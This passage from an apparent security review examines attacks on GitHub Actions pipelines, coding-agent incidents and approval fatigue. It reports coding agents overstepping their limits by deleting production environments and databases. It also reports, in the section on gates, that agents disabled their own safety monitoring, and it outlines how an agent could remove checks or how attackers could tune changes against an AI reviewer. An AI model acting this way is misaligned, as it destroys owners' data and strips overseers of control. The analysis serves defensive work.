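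The 9.4 percent figure is based only on the instructions in the body of each file, so it doesn't measure how many workflows are protected. The researchers didn't label the settings at the top of the file, which contain the agent's permissions and tools. A file that doesn't mention prompt injection may still limit its agent to harmless actions. The sample also includes agents that run on a schedule and may read little text from outsiders.

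The low figure would matter most in projects that give the agent write access or secrets, but this study does not show how many of the other 261 files belong to such projects.

Khelifi and colleagues followed 348 files for their first four months. Edits that changed only the settings rose from 36.7 percent of all edits in the first month to 71.7 percent in the fourth. The researchers suggest that projects were adjusting schedules, permissions and access to tools without changing the task. A maintainer who checked the permissions when the project adopted the agent may be relying on ones that have since changed.

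### What attackers reached in autumn 2026

On September 1, 2026, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, nearly all within 45 minutes. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, describes the findings of the security company Radware, as The Register reported them. Each post contained a command hidden in text that GitHub doesn't display. The command could run only if a workflow pasted that text into a script, as the workflows at Nx and Snowflake had done.

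Radware found evidence in run logs that the command had executed in two cases, but it couldn't say whether the attacker had gained write access or changed any code. The attacker tried 61 repositories, including Trivy's, but that number doesn't show how many projects have the flaw. Two successes in 61 attempts would also be a poor estimate of how common the flaw is, because nobody knows how the attacker chose the targets.

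Radware found the campaign while studying prompt injection, but the campaign's commands were meant for the shell, not an AI model, so projects that had never used an agent were just as exposed. No one has reported that an agent wrote either of the two workflows that ran the command.

Other attackers used stolen GitHub credentials rather than a flaw in a workflow. In a campaign called GhostAction, they added their own workflow, disguised as a security check, that collected secrets and sent them out. Pushing the workflow started it, so no maintainer had to merge anything. With one stolen account, the attackers added the workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

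That wave began on October 7, and within two days the security company Socket had linked it to more than 500 accounts. *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the later totals. An earlier wave, which GitGuardian investigated in September 2025, was far smaller.

Two more groups of attackers worked in a similar way. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that Wiz has tracked since September 15. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) describes another, called wfx-loot, that started on November 10.

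| Campaign | What the attackers reached | Known effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, September 2025 | 817 repositories | 3,325 stolen secrets | GitGuardian |
| Hidden commands, September 2026 | 61 repositories | The command ran in at least two cases | Owen |
| Gheist, from September 2026 | More than 13,500 planted branches | GitHub blocked it in public repositories, but it worked in some private ones | McCarthy and Ramati |
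| GhostAction, October 2026 | More than 30,000 repositories | Attempts to take 3,174 secrets | The Hacker News |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | 61,764 repositories | The malware ran in more than 1,800 | Zorz |

The number of repositories is a poor guide to the damage. In October 2026, GhostAction reached over 36 times as many repositories as in September 2025, but it targeted 3,174 secrets, slightly fewer than it stole in the first wave. Many of the repositories in the later wave probably had no secrets stored for their pipelines. However, the October workflow also searched each project's files and history for keys, and the count of 3,174 may not include any it found.

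The wfx-loot attackers opened a pull request in each of the 61,764 repositories to test whether a stolen credential could write to it. Their malware ran in about 3 percent of the repositories, or roughly 1,850. Researchers may have missed other cases, because the attackers usually reverted the change within a minute and deleted the run's logs. The attackers also set up access to victims' cloud accounts that keeps working after the victims replace every secret.

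The rows of the table overlap. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers put their code into workflow files that the GhostAction attackers had planted, so adding up the rows would count some victims twice.

None of these counts separates projects that use coding agents from projects that don't. StepSecurity thinks the GhostAction attackers most likely got their credentials from password-stealing malware or from earlier leaks. Some may have come from an agent's configuration, but these figures don't distinguish tokens used by agents from tokens used by people. The wfx-loot malware also collected tokens for AI tools, including Cursor and Copilot. This shows that agents' credentials are worth stealing, but not that agents made the theft easier.

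### How many infected machines were pipeline runners

Installing packages also exposes pipelines to attack. Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack that spread through npm packages in late 2025, stole credentials from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian (2026) analyzed 6,943 infected machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets. It also found that 59 percent of the machines were pipeline runners rather than personal computers.

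The share is high partly because each job normally gets a new runner, so a busy project may have counted as dozens of machines, while a programmer with one laptop counted as one. The figure is good evidence that malicious packages often reach pipelines, but it doesn't show that most of the affected organizations lost their secrets through them.

GitGuardian notes that the attackers did not have to manipulate an AI agent, because the credentials were already on the machines. It correctly adds that an agent working on such a machine could reach the same credentials, but its analysis does not include the number of runners that had an agent on them.

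GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 3.2 percent of public commits made with Claude Code's help in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits that year. The company warns against blaming the agent for the difference, since developers decide what to publish.

Another possible explanation is that people who use Claude Code may more often be starting new projects that connect to paid services, and such projects have more keys to leak. The general figure would also include commits made with the agent that carry no trace of it. Comparing the same programmers' commits with and without an agent would be more informative, but it would still measure only secrets in published code, not the permissions that agents write into workflow files.

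## Where each case could have been stopped

In each case, an automated step gave a small, local event a much larger effect. The table compares the cases at the six gate positions: before a run starts, at merge, in what a job may reach, between jobs that share files or caches, at publication or deployment, and at installation. "Access limits" covers what a job or an agent's own session could reach. A gate was absent if nothing at that position could refuse the change, passed if a check allowed it, and bypassed if a check existed but didn't apply to the route the change took.

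| Case | First local action | Automated step that enlarged it | Authority gained | Time to discovery | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Nx merged a title check | A stranger's pull request ran the check, whose token started the publishing workflow | Publishing on npm | Flaw: 6 hours. Theft: 2 days | Merge passed. Access limits and publication absent |
| Snowflake | Snowflake merged a simplified script | Every new issue ran the script | Reading internal Jira projects | Flaw: 5 days | Merge passed. Access limits absent |
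| Cline | Cline added an issue-sorting agent | Nightly release jobs probably loaded an altered cache | Publishing on npm | Flaw: 11 days. Bad release: 14 minutes | Cache separation absent. Publication bypassed |
| Trivy | Aqua added a workflow that ran strangers' code | A pull request started the workflow, and users' pipelines later loaded moved tags | Changing several of Aqua's repositories | Theft: about 2 days. Moved tags: about 3 hours | Access limits and publication absent. Installation absent for most users |
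| Cost Explorer | An engineer let Kiro repair a live system | Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment | An engineer's overly broad role | Not published | Access limits absent. Deployment bypassed |
| PocketOS | Cursor tried to fix a credential mismatch in staging | Railway's API erased the volume at once | The whole hosting account | Not published | Access limits and deployment absent |
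| Replit | The agent kept working during a code freeze | Its changes took effect without a release | The live database, from the start | Not published | Access limits and deployment absent |

Amazon's AI-related retail incident is missing because Amazon hasn't said which outage it was.

People noticed the bad releases within hours, mostly because outsiders were watching the registry or had installed the packages. The credential thefts were much harder to notice. Nx learned that its npm token had been stolen only when malicious packages appeared, and Cline was warned a week before the unauthorized release but still overlooked a token that worked. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for a control that stops stolen credentials from being used.

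### What a working gate would have stopped

Only a few of the answers below are documented, meaning that a gate was running at the time and someone recorded the result. The rest are inferred from how each failure happened.

A rule that kept outsiders' events from starting a workflow would have stopped the attacks on Nx and Trivy, since both relied on `pull_request_target` responding to an outsider (inference). GitHub's new default block works this way, unless a project exempts itself. The Snowflake and Cline attacks are harder to stop this way because those workflows existed to handle outsiders' issues. A maintainer who had to approve each run might have noticed an issue title containing commands, but would have had to look at every issue, which the automation was meant to avoid (inference).

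Anyone who recognized the flaw at merge could have stopped each of the four cases (inference). Nx's required reviews and Snowflake's security scan were in force, but both flaws got through (documented).

Access limits would have helped in more cases than any other measure. A read-only token would have kept Nx's title check from starting the publishing workflow, and without aqua-bot's token there would have been much less to steal through the job at Trivy. A narrower role at AWS, a staging-only token at PocketOS and a separate database at Replit would each have kept the agent from accessing production. All five are inferences, although Amazon comes close to confirming the one about AWS by blaming the role.

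Snowflake's job needed some Jira credential, so using an account with less access would have reduced what a thief could read but would not have prevented the theft (inference). Cline had already limited its sorting job's token (documented), but the attacker probably got around that limit through the cache. Keeping the cache out of the release jobs would probably have stopped the theft at Cline, but it would not have helped in the other cases (inference).

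npm could have blocked the bad releases of both Nx and Cline at publication by refusing tokens, because both attackers published with a stolen token (a safe inference). Cline's approval rule for production releases was in force but didn't stop the attacker, who never used the workflow it covered (documented). A required approver could have blocked Trivy version 0.69.4, because it came out of the release workflow. Preventing the attacker from moving old version tags would have needed a separate rule, because moving a tag is not a release (inference).

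Stopping the three production failures required an approval step in the production system itself. The Decoder reports that the engineers at Amazon didn't need the usual approval from a second person. That person might have refused the Cost Explorer deletion, or might have trusted the engineer and approved it (inference). At PocketOS and Replit, a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete itself would have stopped the deletion if the person asked to confirm had read the request (inference).

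Controls at installation are the best documented. Aqua Security's delay and security review kept version 0.69.4 out of its commercial products, and pinned dependencies protected LiteLLM's official Docker image in March.

Users of Nx and Cline could have protected themselves by waiting two days before installing new versions, since the last malicious Nx packages were gone after about 12 hours and Cline replaced its bad release after eight (inference). Waiting would not have helped trivy-action users, because the attackers changed versions that were already old. Aqua found that they had also copied the original dates and authors onto the malicious commits. Pinning to the original commits would have protected these users (inference). Neither measure recovers a stolen credential, so both protect users better than they protect the project.

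### Merge review had one chance

The Nx and Snowflake cases show that reviewers can miss a dangerous workflow edit at merge. It's harder to show that review is necessary, because flaws that reviewers catch never become incidents, and nobody has counted them. The best evidence comes from attacks that avoided review, such as the GhostAction campaign, in which nobody had a chance to reject the planted workflows.

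At Nx, Snowflake, Cline and Trivy, an outsider could exploit the flaw by opening an issue or a pull request, and nobody had to merge anything the outsider wrote. Reviewers' only chance to catch the flaw was therefore before the project itself merged it. That merge came three days before the theft at Nx and about four months before the one at Trivy.

A second reviewer at Nx would probably have missed the flaw too. It would help more to show the reviewer the workflow's trigger, its token's permissions and the other workflows the token can start. Strumpflohner accepts that reviews will sometimes miss important things, and concludes that a project has to limit the damage when they do. That seems right, so a project needs both merge review and further safeguards after it.

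### What remains after the bad file is gone

Nx, Cline and Aqua each made an incomplete fix that they thought had shut attackers out. Nx still had the same workflow on an old branch, and attackers used it two days after the fix. Cline and Aqua had left some credentials working, which attackers used eight days after the fix at Cline and 18 days after it at Aqua's Trivy project.

Snowflake promptly repaired the script and replaced its credential, and nobody has reported later misuse. This was an easier test because only Wiz is known to have taken the credential, and it had no wish to use it again.

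These cases support the claim that removing a bad file does not contain the problem, but since GitHub's December 2025 change, `pull_request_target` no longer runs workflow files left on old branches. There has been no comparable fix for credentials, although expiry dates help.

A team that has just been attacked is also likely to make mistakes, as Cline did when it deleted the wrong token. Teams should plan for an incomplete cleanup, for example by setting the registry to reject all tokens.

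### Gates where authority increases

A gate is strongest where a change gains authority, by getting access to secrets, being published or being deployed. The cases mostly support this, since limits on access alone would probably have stopped five of the seven. Such limits work without anyone knowing who wrote the change, so they would have applied equally to Kiro, an engineer and a thief. The dispute over who wrote Snowflake's unsafe lines would have mattered much less if the Jira account could have read only the tickets it created.

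Cline's approval rule was bypassed, which shows that such a rule has to be enforced by the system that grants the authority. A project should therefore set its rule at the registry, the cloud provider or the database host, and treat a check inside the workflow as an extra safeguard.

Snowflake's job received its credential legitimately on every run, so an approval step at that point could have separated good runs from bad ones only if someone had read each title. The realistic remedy in this case is a weaker credential.

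The account that a gate checks must not be able to edit the gate. Many projects break this rule without noticing. If a check is a step in a workflow file, and the run uses the file from the pushed commit, an agent that can push a commit can remove the check. Approvals have the same weakness when one party controls both the account that proposes a change and the account that approves it, as in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

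An agent can weaken a control without any attacker. OpenAI reported two incidents in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Administrators can put Anthropic's production check in centrally managed settings and make Claude Code ignore checks defined anywhere else. This works in a company where the administrator and the programmer are different people. In a small project, the maintainer usually administers the repository and the agent often works under the maintainer's account, so the agent may be able to change every rule that applies to it. Such a project should first give the agent its own account without administrative rights.

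### How approvals become routine

More gates mean more decisions, and people who make the same decision all day tend to stop looking closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub over about seven months of 2025. From the earlier half of each person's reviews to the later half, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

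Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approvals of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell between January and June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust. They may be right, but the agents also improved during 2025, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality. Their main evidence for habit is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve, so better code would produce the same pattern.

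The headline increase of 14.5 percentage points should also carry less weight than the 6.7-point increase between the halves, because it compares the earliest tenth of reviews with the latest tenth, which may come mostly from the people who reviewed most.

The evidence is stronger for approvals of an agent's single actions, such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. To test this further, Anthropic arranged a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The study replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

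The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for an AI check that it sells as part of Claude Code. The exact rates may differ in real work, but the drop within a session is what one would expect if people get tired of answering.

Participants interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as consent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent failures and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command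 but not its effect on the user's files.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

These results don't show how well people review workflow edits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission requests separately, and that little is known about whether a programmer who is careful with one is careful with the other.

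### A few human gates, with enforced limits elsewhere

One reply is to ask for people's approval only at the points that matter most, such as a release, and to rely on enforced limits elsewhere. Anthropic's data gives this some support. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single actions, so they evidently pay more attention to larger decisions. But a user may reject a plan just because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often people catch a dangerous one.

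An approval request also has to show what the command will do, for example that a deletion will remove the production database and its backups. Asking less often is not enough, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

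Requiring a person to approve each release is a good way to stop unplanned releases, even if the approver reads no code. The approver is much less likely to catch a bad line in an expected release, which may contain dozens of merged changes. Release approval also can't stop flaws like the ones at Nx and Snowflake from becoming exploitable, because the workflow files containing those flaws took effect without a release.

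Stopping these cases therefore has to depend mainly on the enforced limits. Fatigue doesn't weaken them, but people loosen them. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have switched off its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A limit that interrupts daily work is likely to be gone within a few weeks unless only an administrator can remove it.

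The combination still looks better than frequent approvals. It would have covered Nx, Cline and the three production failures while requiring only a few decisions a week from most teams. It would have done less for Snowflake, where the job needed a credential and nobody was releasing anything. Teams that deploy after every merge would have to slow down or limit human approval to their most critical systems, as Amazon's retail business reportedly did.

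### AI reviewers as gates

In Anthropic's study, the AI check in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and it worked as well late in a session as early in one. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed.

The safety company Apollo Research then tested the check with artificial attacks. The check missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described this kind of screening as confined to research, but Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users in August.

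For single actions, an AI check is probably a better gate than a person who has to answer dozens of requests. There is less evidence that this holds for changes to pipelines. Auto mode checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It might well have blocked a deletion like the one at PocketOS (inference). But an edit to a workflow that prints pull request titles is easy to undo and looks harmless, so the check would probably have allowed it (inference).

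Ogenrwot and colleagues found that reviewing pull requests is already the most common job for agents in pipelines, but these cases provide little evidence of how well agents do it. At Snowflake, the documented miss was by a security scan, and the two companies still disagree about whether an AI reviewer looked at the flaw. The AI reviewer at ambient-code recognized two crude attacks. An AI reviewer could read every workflow file and permission setting in a repository each time somebody changes one line, which few people would do. That might have caught the flaw at Nx if the project had given the reviewer access to the settings, but nobody has tested this approach on the cases described here.

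When an AI reviewer uses a publicly available model, an attacker can also run that model privately on a malicious change and keep rewriting the change until the model accepts it. Human reviewers are less attentive, but it is harder for an attacker to test a change on them in advance.

An AI reviewer is safest when it can block changes but its approval can't replace a person's. Its mistakes can then delay work, but they don't give an attacker any new authority. GitHub now lets projects count an AI reviewer's approval toward the number of approvals they require, and in projects that do, fooling the reviewer can be enough to get a change merged. Anthropic itself still advises having people review high-stakes changes to production.

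Auto mode may also shift the burden to code reviewers. Anthropic reports that its business users who adopted the mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests.

### What each arrangement costs

| Arrangement | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each action | Dozens or hundreds of decisions a day | Most dangerous commands, in Anthropic's test |
| Human review at merge | Waiting time, a median of 13.5 hours in the later reviews that Yu and colleagues studied | Flaws that depend on settings outside the changed lines |
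| Limits on tokens, secrets and network access | Setup for each new task, and some broken jobs | Misuse of access the job really needs |
| No shared cache in release jobs | A few more minutes of building each night at Cline | Attacks that don't use the cache |
| Human approval at release | Somebody has to be available, even for an urgent repair | A bad change in a release that people expect |
| Waiting before installation | Late security fixes | Moved tags, and anything nobody notices in time |
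| AI review | Computing for each check, and some mistaken refusals | 11 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test |

A company can keep a release manager on call, but a volunteer who maintains a library alone can't get a second person's approval. Settings that need attention only once give that maintainer the most protection for the effort: a read-only default for job tokens, a registry that rejects stored tokens, and a separate account for the agent.
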